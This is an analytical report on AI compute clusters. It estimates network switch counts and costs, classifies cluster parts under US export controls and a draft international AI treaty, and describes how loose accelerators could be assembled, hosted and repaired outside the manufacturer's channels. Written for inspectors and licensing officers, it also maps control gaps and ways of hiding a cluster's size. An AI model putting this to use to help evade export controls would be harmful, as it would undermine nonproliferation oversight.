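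Clusters of 72-accelerator racks need more switches than the formula suggests. A GB200 rack holds 18 trays of four accelerators, and NVIDIA connects the four accelerators in a tray to four different leaves. Each leaf therefore serves one rack and uses only 18 of its 32 server ports. The spine switches also have empty ports. For 9,216 accelerators, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the GB200 lists 512 leaves, 384 spine switches and 144 core switches, a total of 1,040. A network of fully used 64-port switches would need only 720.

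Networks for the newer GB300 racks also leave some switch capacity unused. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* explains that a leaf switch could serve three racks but connects only two, to suit the software.

| Design | Accelerators | Switches | Switches per 1,000 accelerators | Transceivers per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 servers, InfiniBand | 1,016 | 48 | 47 | 2 |
| B300 servers, two-plane Ethernet | 1,024 | 48 | 47 | 4 |
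| B300 servers, InfiniBand | 4,608 | 100 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Rubin servers, InfiniBand | 1,152 | 24 | 21 | not listed |
| GB300 racks, two-plane Ethernet | 576 | 44 | 76 | 4 |
| GB200 racks, InfiniBand | 1,152 | 130 | 113 | not listed |

NVIDIA's own designs for clusters of about 1,000 accelerators use from about 20 to more than 110 switches. A switch count is therefore of little use to an analyst who doesn't know both the accelerator model and the switch model.

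The table leaves out the NVLink switches inside the racks. A GB200 rack comes with nine trays of them, 72 network adapters and eight power shelves, according to NVIDIA's GB200 reference design (2025). Shipping papers for spare or dismantled racks could list these trays as "switches", but the trays can't replace the leaf and spine switches of a scale-out network. Rack-scale systems shorten the rest of the parts list. NVIDIA describes a Vera Rubin cluster that holds 1,008 accelerators in 14 racks, while the B200 cluster of that size fills 38.

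### The network's share of the cost

*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) priced a cluster of 1,024 H100s for companies that rent out computing capacity. NVIDIA's standard design cost about $318,000 per eight-accelerator server, excluding storage. The server and its network adapters accounted for $270,000 of this.

The other $48,000, or 15 percent of the total, paid for switches, transceivers, cables, racks, power distribution units and management servers, and possibly software licences. The network's share was therefore less than 15 percent, unless it includes the adapters. Patel and Nishball also worked out a cheaper design at $283,000 per server. They cut the cost of the server itself to about $256,400, which leaves $26,600, or 9 percent, for everything else.

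One study found that costs rise in proportion to the number of accelerators up to 2,048, the most that a two-layer fat tree of 64-port switches can connect. Beyond that, the network accounts for a larger share of the cost. If the whole $48,000 grew as fast as the number of switches per accelerator, it would reach $80,000 in the cluster of 16,384, or 23 percent of the total. The true figure is probably lower, because the number of racks and power distribution units per accelerator doesn't grow in this way.

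Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* takes its server and network prices from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't an independent check on these shares. It also counts everything in the cluster outside the servers as networking. Epoch AI's figures are more useful for comparing the network's cost with that of the whole site. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the network takes 15 percent of the hardware budget, it accounts for about a tenth of the data centre's total cost.

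For the cluster of 1,016 accelerators, this comes to $34 million for the servers and about $6 million for everything else. A buyer who can afford the servers can probably afford the network, but may not find anyone willing to sell it.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

A real cluster may have far fewer parts than NVIDIA's lists give for a cluster of its size. The lists describe a generously equipped network, and NVIDIA sells most of the parts on them. Patel and Nishball warn readers that suppliers will try to sell them more than they need.

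**Copper in place of fibre.** NVIDIA's standard design puts the leaf and spine switches in their own racks, too far from the servers for copper cable. Putting a leaf switch in each server rack allows copper to replace the fibre between servers and leaves. This removes half the transceivers in a two-layer network, and Patel and Nishball estimate that it cuts the cost of the compute network by about 35 percent. It also increases congestion, because all eight accelerators in a server then send their traffic through the same leaf. Another layout keeps the fibre to the servers but puts the leaf and spine racks side by side and connects them with copper. This also removes half the transceivers, without the extra congestion, but the thick cables can block airflow.

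Builders often give the leaves fewer links to the spine than to the servers, just as the largest clusters have fewer links between islands than within them. Patel and Nishball recommend a ratio of 2 to 1 for small clusters, which reduces the spine from 16 switches to eight. Meta used 7 to 1 between the sections of a cluster of 24,000 H100s. With a 7 to 1 ratio between the spine and the core, the 16,384-accelerator cluster would need roughly 840 switches and 35,000 cables, compared with 1,280 switches and 49,152 cables for the full network.

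Thinning also lets a cluster grow larger before it needs a third layer. *RailX* (2025), a proposal for a cheaper type of network, calculates that with a ratio of 3 to 1, two layers of 64-port switches can connect 3,072 chips instead of 2,048, but the bandwidth between the two halves of the cluster falls to a third. How much this slows training depends on the model and how engineers divide the work.

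**Fewer adapters or links per accelerator.** Some companies put four network adapters in an eight-accelerator server instead of eight, so that two accelerators share each one. This halves the server's bandwidth and the number of cables, transceivers and switches. Cisco's single-plane design for GB300 racks similarly reduces the number of parts by leaving one of the two 400 Gb/s ports on every adapter unused.

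These are the approximate effects on the cluster of 1,016 accelerators:

| Design | Switches | Transceivers per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's list | 48 | 2 |
| Copper between servers and leaves | 48 | 1 |
| Half as many links from leaves to spine | 40 | 1.5 |
| Four adapters per server | 24 | 1 |
| All three changes | 20 | 0.25 |

The last row is an extreme case, and such a cluster would be poor at some kinds of training. But a buyer with only 20 switches and about 250 transceivers could still have 1,000 accelerators working together, so a low transceiver count is weak evidence that a cluster is small.

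An inspector who knows about the switches faces the same uncertainty in estimating the number of accelerators. A shipment of 48 switches with 64 ports each would fit a full-bandwidth cluster of 1,024 accelerators. With half the adapters and half the links to the spine, the same switches could connect about 2,400. The formulas don't apply if the builder doesn't use a fat tree. The RailX design, for example, uses optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another, and would connect 65,536 chips with an eighth of the full bandwidth between the two halves of the cluster.

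Other mistakes make the estimate too high or leave parts out. In NVIDIA's B200 design, the compute and storage networks use the same model of switch, so purchase records would show 64 of them. An analyst who assumed all 64 belonged to the compute network would infer a cluster of about 1,365 accelerators, a third too many.

Spares are also easy to forget. The switch, cable and transceiver counts for the B200 compute network match the arithmetic almost exactly, so the list appears to contain no spares. Yet Patel and Nishball report that transceivers fail often, mostly because of their lasers. A buyer who expects trouble getting replacements has a reason to order extra at the start, so an order somewhat above two transceivers per accelerator doesn't necessarily mean the buyer has more accelerators than declared.

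Finally, the published figures contain errors. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for the two-plane B300 cluster lists 8,192 cables for 2,048 accelerators in the detailed parts list but only 4,096 in an overview table. The larger number fits two planes. The parts list for the 4,608-accelerator cluster has 2,034 transceivers where the arithmetic gives 2,304, which looks like two swapped digits. For 9,216 Rubin accelerators, one NVIDIA page lists 64 spine switches and NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the same system lists 72, though 64 would be enough. An analyst using a number from these tables should divide it by the number of accelerators and check that the ratio makes sense.

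## Which of these parts the law controls, and which draft agreements would

US export law controls AI accelerators and any computer that contains them, but it is much looser about the rest of a cluster. Whether a switch or a host server needs a licence usually depends on whether it encrypts data, what the buyer is building, and who the buyer is. The most detailed draft of an international agreement has a similar gap, because it counts networking, power and cooling equipment as AI hardware but applies its sales controls only to chips and the machines that make them.

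### Accelerators and the machines that contain them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the US export control system, keeps the *Commerce Control List*, a catalogue of controlled products. Each entry has a code and sets out the countries to which exports require a licence. A product that falls under US jurisdiction but fits no entry is labelled EAR99, and a seller can usually export it without a licence.

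Code 3A090 covers AI chips. Its main test is total processing performance, which is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the stricter class, 3A090.a. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has high performance per square millimetre. A second class, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips, and a third covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. This third class excludes memory packaged with a processor, so the memory in a finished accelerator doesn't need its own licence.

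Code 4A090 extends the control to computers, assemblies and components that contain even one such chip, so it covers populated baseboards, complete servers and full racks. One company asked for an exemption for products with a single controlled chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refused, because the exemption would have let sellers evade the control by building chips into larger products.

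Many servers also encrypt data, which can put them under a different code. To keep the control on AI servers when this happens, nine codes have a ".z" paragraph for products that also meet the AI thresholds. Inspectors can use the suffix, because a server listed as 5A002.z should contain controlled accelerators and one listed as plain 5A002 should not.

On paper, the most strictly controlled class needs a licence for every country under the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the worldwide requirement was still in the published regulations in August 2026. The licence requirement for China is older and doesn't depend on the 2025 rule.

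In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming it would deny licences to sell the H200 and comparable chips to China, and began deciding applications case by case, with conditions that include independent testing in the United States. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may therefore be there legally, and an analyst should look for a licence before counting it as smuggled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in the version of February 2025, requires a licence when a Chinese-owned buyer outside China wants chips of the weaker class, even in a country for which no licence is otherwise needed. It doesn't mention the stronger class, presumably because the worldwide requirement already covered it. If officials don't enforce that requirement, the wording alone leaves it unclear whether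 these buyers need a licence for the most powerful chips. A licensing officer should therefore work from both the regulation and the guidance on these buyers that the Bureau issued in May.

### Why link speed stopped being a test

The first version of the chip control, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded both a performance threshold and a threshold for bandwidth, the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. The bandwidth threshold was 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Limiting the rule by bandwidth made some sense because it was aimed at large clusters, and a chip with slow links is less useful in a group.

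NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with their NVLink speed cut to 400 GB/s in total. The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used for AI. Its links ran at 200 GB/s in each direction, less than half the H100's 450 GB/s, but still four times as fast as the 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) adapter that would connect it to the rest of a cluster.

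The Bureau concluded that chips outside the 2022 control could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. In October 2023 it removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter and added the density test, which keeps a buyer from replacing a few restricted chips with many small ones. In reply to one comment in the 2023 notice, the Bureau mistakenly wrote that it was retaining the bandwidth parameter, but the revised entry has no such test.

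Link speed still matters indirectly, because the rules are lighter for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, lists a high-bandwidth connection socket among the features that suggest a chip was designed for data centres.

### Boards and hosts without accelerators

An empty baseboard contains no accelerator, so 4A090 doesn't normally apply to it. An older entry, 4A003.c, might apply because it covers assemblies designed to combine processors into a computer that exceeds 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to NVIDIA's specifications. The formula multiplies this by 0.3 for most processors, so eight H100s score about 160. An empty H100 baseboard therefore appears to need a licence for China.

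The same reasoning gives a different result for newer hardware. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, and NVIDIA gave the B300 very little 64-bit capacity. Eight B300s together perform about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 3. An empty B300 baseboard would therefore probably come under a looser code, even though it is the more useful part for AI.

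A host server without accelerators is also well below 70. It usually falls under 4A994, a code for ordinary computers that carries only an anti-terrorism control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) describes this control as a licence requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so selling the host to an ordinary customer in China needs no licence under that code.

### Switches, adapters and optics

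Code 4A003.g looks as if it should cover the whole scale-out network, because it applies to equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s (16 Gb/s) in one direction. A single 400 Gb/s link in an H100 cluster is 25 times that speed.

The entry covers much less than this suggests. It excludes passive equipment, such as plain copper cables and optical fibre. It also excludes internal connections and "network access controllers", a term that seems to describe network adapters. In 2023 the Bureau said it would not classify a router or switch in Category 4, the part of the list for computers, even if the device met the performance limits for AI hardware. It explained that the AI controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment.

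NVIDIA's NVLink switch trays are harder to classify. They join accelerators into one machine, which is close to the purpose described in 4A003.g, and they are not ordinary telecommunications equipment. But a tray that connects parts of a single rack could count as an internal connection. An officer who finds NVLink trays shipped without a rack should ask the Bureau for a classification.

The export-control code for most network equipment depends on how it uses encryption. Code 5A002 covers networking products that can keep data confidential by encrypting it with a key longer than 56 bits, which practically all modern encryption uses. Cryptography used only to check identities or detect tampering doesn't count. The code also excludes switches that use standard encryption only for their own administration. A switch would normally fall under 5A002 if it encrypts the traffic passing through it,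 and under 5A991, a less restrictive telecommunications code, if it only forwards traffic.

Products that ordinary customers can buy from stock and install themselves may move from 5A002 to 5A992, which has looser controls. The Bureau may consider a product's price, the skill it requires and its typical customers when deciding whether it qualifies. A large data-centre switch is less likely to qualify than a network card. Even under 5A002, an exporter may not need an individual licence, because licence exception ENC covers certain encryption products.

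The code can differ between versions of one product. For example, NVIDIA sells its ConnectX-7 network adapter with encryption enabled or disabled. An officer therefore needs the manufacturer's classification for the exact part number, because an invoice that says only "400G adapter" doesn't identify the version. A plain optical transceiver doesn't encrypt data, so it usually comes under 5A991 or EAR99. A planned US ban on importing Chinese transceivers would restrict American buyers but wouldn't stop buyers in China from getting them.

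Two switches of equal speed would serve an AI training cluster equally well even if their encryption differed, but that difference may mean that one needs a licence or an exception while the other needs neither.

The 2 GB/s entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports with military uses, and Britain and the European Union have it too. The United States first introduced the AI chip entries on its own, so a buyer who orders from a European company may face similar rules for network equipment but different ones for accelerators.

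### Parts for a "supercomputer"

A product that needs no licence for most customers may need one if it is going into a large cluster. Section 744.23 requires a licence for listed products when the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. It covers installation, maintenance and repair as well as construction, so it applies to a replacement part for a cluster that is already running.

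The Bureau defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. That volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly the size of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them would reach the definition's threshold of 100 petaflops. They would need about 190 servers, which fit easily into a room of that size. A cluster of 1,016 H100s would reach only 68 petaflops, so it would not be a supercomputer. A cluster of 16,384 would reach 11 times the threshold.

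A cluster of B300s reaches the 32-bit threshold first. Each chip can do about 75 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the cluster meets the definition at roughly 2,700 chips, which have the AI capacity of about 6,700 H100s. That is more than four times the AI capacity at which a cluster of H100s meets the definition. The Bureau wrote the definition in terms of scientific computing, and it has become a poorer guide to AI capacity as chips have specialised.

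Besides the AI codes, the product list in section 744.23 includes computers, assemblies and components under 4A003, 4A994, 5A002 and 5A992. A host server that a Chinese bank could buy without a licence therefore needs one if the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer. The list also includes integrated circuits under several codes that can apply to the chips inside a switch.

It is less clear whether the section covers complete switches. Switches classified under 5A991 are not on the list. Those under 5A002 or 5A992 have a listed code, but the section refers to a "computer, 'electronic assembly,' or 'component'", and a finished switch doesn't clearly fit any of these. An officer could reasonably argue that it is a component of the larger machine. A seller in doubt should ask the Bureau.

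The requirement depends on what the seller knows. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The quantities in an order can also be evidence. A full-bandwidth network for 1,500 H100s would use about 70 switches with 64 ports each and 3,000 two-port transceivers. A cloud company might order the same equipment for ordinary computing, so the quantity is a reason to ask what the equipment is for but doesn't prove knowledge by itself. The Bureau can also remove the uncertainty by telling a seller that its sales to a particular buyer need a licence.

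Once the section applies, no licence exception, including ENC, is available for supercomputer parts, and the Bureau generally presumes that it will refuse a licence for China. If a foreign product outside the rule does the same job, the Bureau decides case by case, which could help an American company that competes with Chinese switch makers.

In 2022 the Bureau expected the section to bring in only five additional licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on AI chips and computers. Sellers who know they would be supplying a supercomputer may drop the sale, and those who don't know have no reason to apply, so the number of applications would be a poor measure of how much equipment reaches such clusters.

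Under the foreign direct product rules, a product made abroad can fall under US jurisdiction if it comes from certain American technology or software, or from a plant that depends on them. A switch made in Asia could therefore need a US licence. That requirement is harder to enforce against a company with no American business, especially if both the seller and the buyer are in China.

### Power, cooling and listed buyers

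Transformers, batteries, pumps and chillers are mostly EAR99. A few entries on the Commerce Control List come close enough to data-centre equipment that an officer should check them:

- Code 3A003 covers closed systems that cool electronics by spraying them with a non-conducting fluid. Cooling systems that pump liquid through metal plates don't fit the description.
- Code 3A226 covers power supplies that deliver at least 100 volts and 500 amps for eight hours, with current or voltage stable to better than 0.1 percent. Large data-centre supplies may reach the power level, but they don't ordinarily need such stability.
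- Code 3A225 covers certain motor drives and other frequency changers that run at 600 hertz or more. Drives for pumps and fans normally run far slower.

The last two are nuclear non-proliferation controls and have nothing to do with AI.

Whether a part needs an export licence can depend more on the buyer than on the product. The Entity List names organisations that the United States considers a security risk, and for many of them the licence requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods. In 2022 the Bureau tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including seven national supercomputing centres and the computer maker Sugon. An American chiller that a seller could export without a licence to an ordinary Chinese company would need one to go to any of these centres. For cables, power and cooling, an officer should therefore check the customer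 and the delivery address before spending much time on the specifications.

### How a draft agreement defines a cluster

US law sets the threshold for a supercomputer at about 1,500 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets the threshold for a "covered chip cluster" at 16. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and places every covered cluster in a monitored facility.

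A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is the memory of 16 H100s. Two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it. Each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so a single eight-chip Blackwell server would exceed the limit.

The draft gives three ways in which chips can count as one cluster:

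- They are in the same place. The examples include three H100 servers in one building, with no mention of a cable between them.
- The total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gb/s.
- They are networked to work together, at any speed.

The bandwidth threshold is very low for a data centre, where one 400 Gb/s adapter is 16 times as fast. Scher and colleagues set it above the speed of internet connections outside data centres so that private individuals would not break the rule by accident. The test is mainly useful for chips at separate sites, because if a fast enough link joins the sites, inspectors don't have to prove that the chips worked on the same model. A slower link doesn't exempt the chips, because the third test still applies if they work together.

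The capacity limit follows from the limits on training. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where training would require monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the draft bans it. A smuggler with a few servers could therefore do some unmonitored training, but building a prohibited model would be slow. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread one training run across many small groups.

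The draft defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, but its articles on sales mostly refer to chips. Members could sell AI chips to one another with tracking, and would generally refuse to sell them to anyone else. Other advanced chips, meaning those made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, would need authorisation only when they go to non-members. That requirement would cover modern server processors and many switch chips sold separately. The draft is unclear on whether it would also cover a finished switch that contains such a chip.

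These rules would leave switches and host servers freely available to a member country that is cheating. But the register of declared clusters must list the chips' "associated interconnects", so inspectors could compare a site's network with the number of chips it reports. The draft also provides for monitoring the production of "relevant hardware" and leaves the definition to an annex, where negotiators could add baseboards or large switches without changing the rest of the agreement.

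Other proposals have the same emphasis. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing agreements on AI. Its table of restrictions on acquiring hardware lists AI chips, other chips and chip-making equipment, but not network, power or cooling equipment.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone might assemble a covered cluster from loose accelerators. They would have members make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent, but would not require them to register every chip. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters. That looks optimistic if, as Epoch AI estimates, several hundred thousand H100-equivalents have already been smuggled to China, although most known cases involved complete servers rather than loose chips.

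### Limiting how chips connect

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or delays between chips. These limits are meant to let people run existing models while making it impractical to train large new ones. This could work because a small group of chips can often run a finished model with little communication outside the group.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's technical body impose such limits at declared sites, where inspectors could check the cables and switches. This would make declared chips harder to misuse but would not affect smuggled chips at a secret site.

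A stronger version would build the limit into the chip. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described a scheme called a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate at full speed only with a particular group of other chips, and much more slowly with everything else. A buyer who smuggled many small groups could not join them into one large cluster. Ordinary switches would not get around the limit, because it would be in the chips themselves.

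The most immediate objection to on-chip controls is that they would come too late for the H100s and Blackwell chips already in circulation, which lack them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state working in secret, and they knew of little progress in the year after that estimate. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, but only if the authorities are already tracking those chips, which by definition excludes any that were successfully smuggled.

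Choosing the size of the group is also difficult. One 72-accelerator Blackwell rack counts as about 180 H100-equivalents, or 11 times the limit in the draft agreement. A smaller group would be safer but would make the chips less useful to legitimate customers. Expert parallelism creates heavy traffic even when a model is only answering questions, so a traffic limit tight enough to prevent training could also slow permitted work. Legitimate owners would need a way to replace a failed chip in a fixed group. That procedure would need strong protection, because anyone who could misuse it could form new groups.

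A restriction on communication also becomes less effective if engineers learn to train models with less communication. The failure of the 2022 link-speed threshold shows that a bandwidth limit needs to be tested against the best available training methods, and retested as they improve. It doesn't show that a fixed set would fail, because the threshold allowed much faster links than a fixed set would.

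### The status of each part

The table shows the rules that usually apply to a sale to China. The supercomputer rule applies only if the seller has the necessary knowledge, and selling any of these parts to a buyer on the Entity List may require a licence.

| Part | Usual US code | Licence for an ordinary buyer in China? | On the supercomputer rule's list? | Sales control in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
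|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, alone or in boards, servers and racks | 3A090, 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph | Yes | Some codes, but a licence is needed anyway | Yes |
| Empty H100 baseboard | Probably 4A003.c | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| Empty B300 baseboard | Probably 4A994 | Probably not | Yes, if 4A994 | None specified |
| Host server without accelerators | 4A994, 5A992 or 5A002 | Usually not | Yes | Its chips, for non-members |
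| NVLink switch tray | Unclear, possibly 4A003.g | Unclear | Yes, if 4A003.g | Its chips, for non-members |
| Switch that encrypts traffic | 5A002 or 5A992 | Sometimes | Unclear for a complete switch | Its chips, for non-members |
| Switch that only forwards traffic | 5A991 | Usually not | No | Its chips, for non-members |
| Network adapter | 5A002, 5A992 or 5A991 | Usually not | Depends on the code | Its chips, for non-members |
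| Optical transceivers and cables | 5A991 or EAR99 | Usually not | No | None specified |
| Power and cooling equipment | Mostly EAR99 | Usually not | No | None specified |

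## Boards and host servers for loose chips

An ordinary buyer in China can usually import a host server without a US licence, and probably an empty B300 baseboard too. The buyer's ability to use loose accelerators therefore depends more on who makes the matching parts than on the law. Plug-in cards work in ordinary servers. Bare modules need a baseboard whose switch chips come only from NVIDIA. The chips in NVIDIA's newer racks are of little use outside the rack.

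### Cards and modules

A plug-in card goes into a PCI Express (PCIe) slot, the standard slot for expansion cards. The server powers the card and blows air through its heat sink. Many companies, some of them Chinese, make servers that hold eight of these cards. An H100 card draws 350 watts, half as much as an H100 module, and does 16-bit arithmetic at about three-quarters of the module's speed.

PCIe cards fall further behind modules in communication speed. A full-width PCIe 5.0 slot carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, while the H100 module's NVLink carries 450 GB/s. DeepSeek still built a cluster from about 10,000 A100 cards, so the slower link doesn't rule out large clusters.

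A bare module plugs into a baseboard of the same generation, not a PCIe slot, through connectors on its underside. The baseboard gives it power, a PCIe link to the host processors, and NVLink. The server around the board also has to remove an unusual amount of heat. Supermicro's brochure *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* describes an air-cooled server, about 36 centimetres tall, for eight B300 modules that draw 1,100 watts each. Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster B300 Front IO* (2025) lists six 6,600-watt power supplies for such a server, three of them as backup. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) reports that an entire rack of general-purpose servers supports up to about 12 kilowatts, which is less than one complete B300 server draws.

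Modules from one generation don't work on a board made for another. The H100 and H200 share a format called SXM5, while ServeTheHome's *New Shots of the NVIDIA HGX B200* identifies the B200's board as SXM6. NVIDIA also moved the switch chips on the B200's board from one side to the centre, which shortens the longest links. An analyst who finds modules and boards in separate shipments should check that they belong to the same generation before counting them as usable servers.

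### What the switch chips do

An H100 baseboard carries four NVSwitch chips, which let any two of its eight modules exchange data at the full 450 GB/s in each direction.

Without switches, a designer would have to divide each module's links among the other seven, giving each pair 450 ÷ 7 = 64 GB/s, about the same as PCIe. The loss is small when every module sends equal amounts to all the others, because the seven links still add up to 450 GB/s. It is much larger when a module communicates with only a few others. In a tensor-parallel group of four, each module would have 3 × 64 = 192 GB/s to the rest of its group, less than half the 450 GB/s available with switches. Patel and colleagues noted in 2024 that AMD and Intel connected their accelerators directly, and that this reduced the bandwidth between them.

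Direct links work better in small groups. NVIDIA itself sold a four-module H100 board with no switch chips, which gives each pair 150 GB/s.

On a third-party board with neither switch chips nor direct links, the modules would have to communicate over PCIe, at about a seventh of NVLink's speed for an H100 and a fourteenth for a B200. The machine would resemble a server full of plug-in cards, but with faster chips and more heat. It could still run trained models that fit on one accelerator and do training that needs little communication. It would be a poor choice for tensor parallelism, which is the main reason to buy modules.

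### Who makes the boards, and what could replace them

NVIDIA designs the baseboards, and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron build them. Server companies buy the boards and build hosts around them. NVIDIA offers its HGX platform as a single baseboard with eight modules, so a bare module on the market has usually been removed from a board or taken from a stock of spares.

The source of loose modules affects an analyst's estimate of what a buyer lacks. If 800 working modules came off their boards, about 100 empty boards should exist, perhaps on their way to the same buyer. If the modules were salvaged from boards that failed, the buyer is short of boards.

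Small-scale substitutes exist. Hobbyists run NVIDIA's V100 modules, which date from 2017, in ordinary computers with third-party adapters. Chinese workshops have rebuilt RTX 4090 gaming cards on new circuit boards with twice the original memory. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet, found independent Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards of banned NVIDIA products and modify them by hand. This work takes considerable skill, but it involves one or a few accelerators at a time. There is no well-documented case of anyone producing a substitute for an eight-module H100 or B200 board in quantity.

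The circuit board itself would probably not stop a Chinese manufacturer. Chinese companies are among the world's largest makers of circuit boards and supply some of those in NVIDIA's AI servers. The switch chips are much harder to replace, because only NVIDIA makes a part that works with NVLink in these modules. A workshop could try to salvage them, but a dead H100 board yields at most four, enough for one replacement board. Salvage can therefore keep the number of full-speed boards from falling, but can't raise it above the number NVIDIA's supply chain has produced.

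The supply of used boards is also limited. They can come from broken or retired servers, and there is little public record of the trade in them. A few dozen would be enough for a research group with several hundred modules. A cluster of 16,384 accelerators needs 2,048, and that many matching empty boards seem unlikely to reach the second-hand market while their modules are still valuable. The bulk buyers in the known smuggling cases avoided the problem by buying boards with modules already installed or complete servers.

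### Processors and memory

Ordinary data centres also buy most of the parts in a host server. Besides the processor cores and two terabytes of memory, NVIDIA asks for a B300 host to have eight full-width PCIe links to the baseboard, at least 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and a security chip that checks the software as the machine starts.

A cluster of 16,384 accelerators would need 2,048 such hosts, with 4,096 processors and about four petabytes of memory. With 32 memory slots per server, as in one of Supermicro's B300 models, it would need about 65,000 memory modules. These quantities are large for one customer but small relative to the world market, where manufacturers ship more than ten million servers a year. Hosts that fit an eight-module baseboard are more specialised, and a buyer of loose boards has to find them or have someone adapt a design.

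In January 2026, Intel told investors that it couldn't make enough server processors to meet demand, and in February *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reported that the price of conventional memory had risen sharply. These shortages raise the cost of a host and may delay it, but are unlikely to stop a buyer who has already paid black-market prices for accelerators. In mid-2025, traders in China were asking more than 3 million yuan (about $418,000) for a server with eight B200s, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

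If an agreement or a tighter rule cut off Intel and AMD processors, a Chinese buyer would have domestic alternatives. Hygon's processors use the same x86 instruction set as Intel's, and Huawei's Kunpeng line uses Arm. NVIDIA publishes drivers for both instruction sets, but not for the one used by Loongson, another Chinese processor maker. CXMT makes server memory in China.

Older Chinese processors would fall short of NVIDIA's recommendations. Huawei's original Kunpeng 920, from 2019, has up to 64 cores, more than the 48 NVIDIA recommends. But a pair has about 375 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a quarter below the minimum, and their PCIe links run at half the speed of PCIe 5.0. Newer Chinese designs come closer to the recommendations.

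A weak host slows a training cluster less than these comparisons might suggest. Accelerators do most of the arithmetic, and those in an eight-module server can exchange data over NVLink without the host processors. They can also send data straight to a network adapter for transfer to other servers. Poor host processors would make it slower to load data and save copies of the model, but good accelerators would still be useful.

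China also has manufacturers that know how to build host servers for H100 and H200 boards. They built eight-module servers for the H800 while it was legal to sell in China, and later for the H20, a weaker chip of the same generation that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market.

### Firmware, drivers and support

A complete set of parts still needs software to work as one machine. A management controller monitors temperatures, controls the fans and lets operators restart the server remotely. It must communicate with the accelerators on the baseboard, so a host with unsuitable firmware may fail to detect them or let them overheat. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, makes the controller chip in NVIDIA's latest design.

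NVIDIA's Fabric Manager program works with the driver to initialise the accelerators, and it monitors NVLink and the switch chips for errors. Jobs on several NVSwitch-connected accelerators fail to start if the program isn't running, according to *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?*, a support page from the cloud company DigitalOcean. A frequent cause is a mismatch between the program's version and the driver's, which DigitalOcean tells customers to fix by updating the installed packages. If an inspector finds eight accelerators that can't run a job together, the hardware may still be sound, and a routine update might make them work.

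NVIDIA distributes this software publicly, so a smuggled server can still run without the company's support. Losing that support matters more when a fault is hard to diagnose or a part fails. Outside China, NVIDIA usually replaces defective accelerators under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to industry sources quoted by BNN Bloomberg. It can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China.

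### Repair without the manufacturer

Independent companies have filled part of that gap. A Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg described around a dozen Chinese firms that were repairing restricted accelerators in July 2025, mostly H100s and A100s. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could reproduce a customer's data centre. A second firm could repair up to 200 a month.

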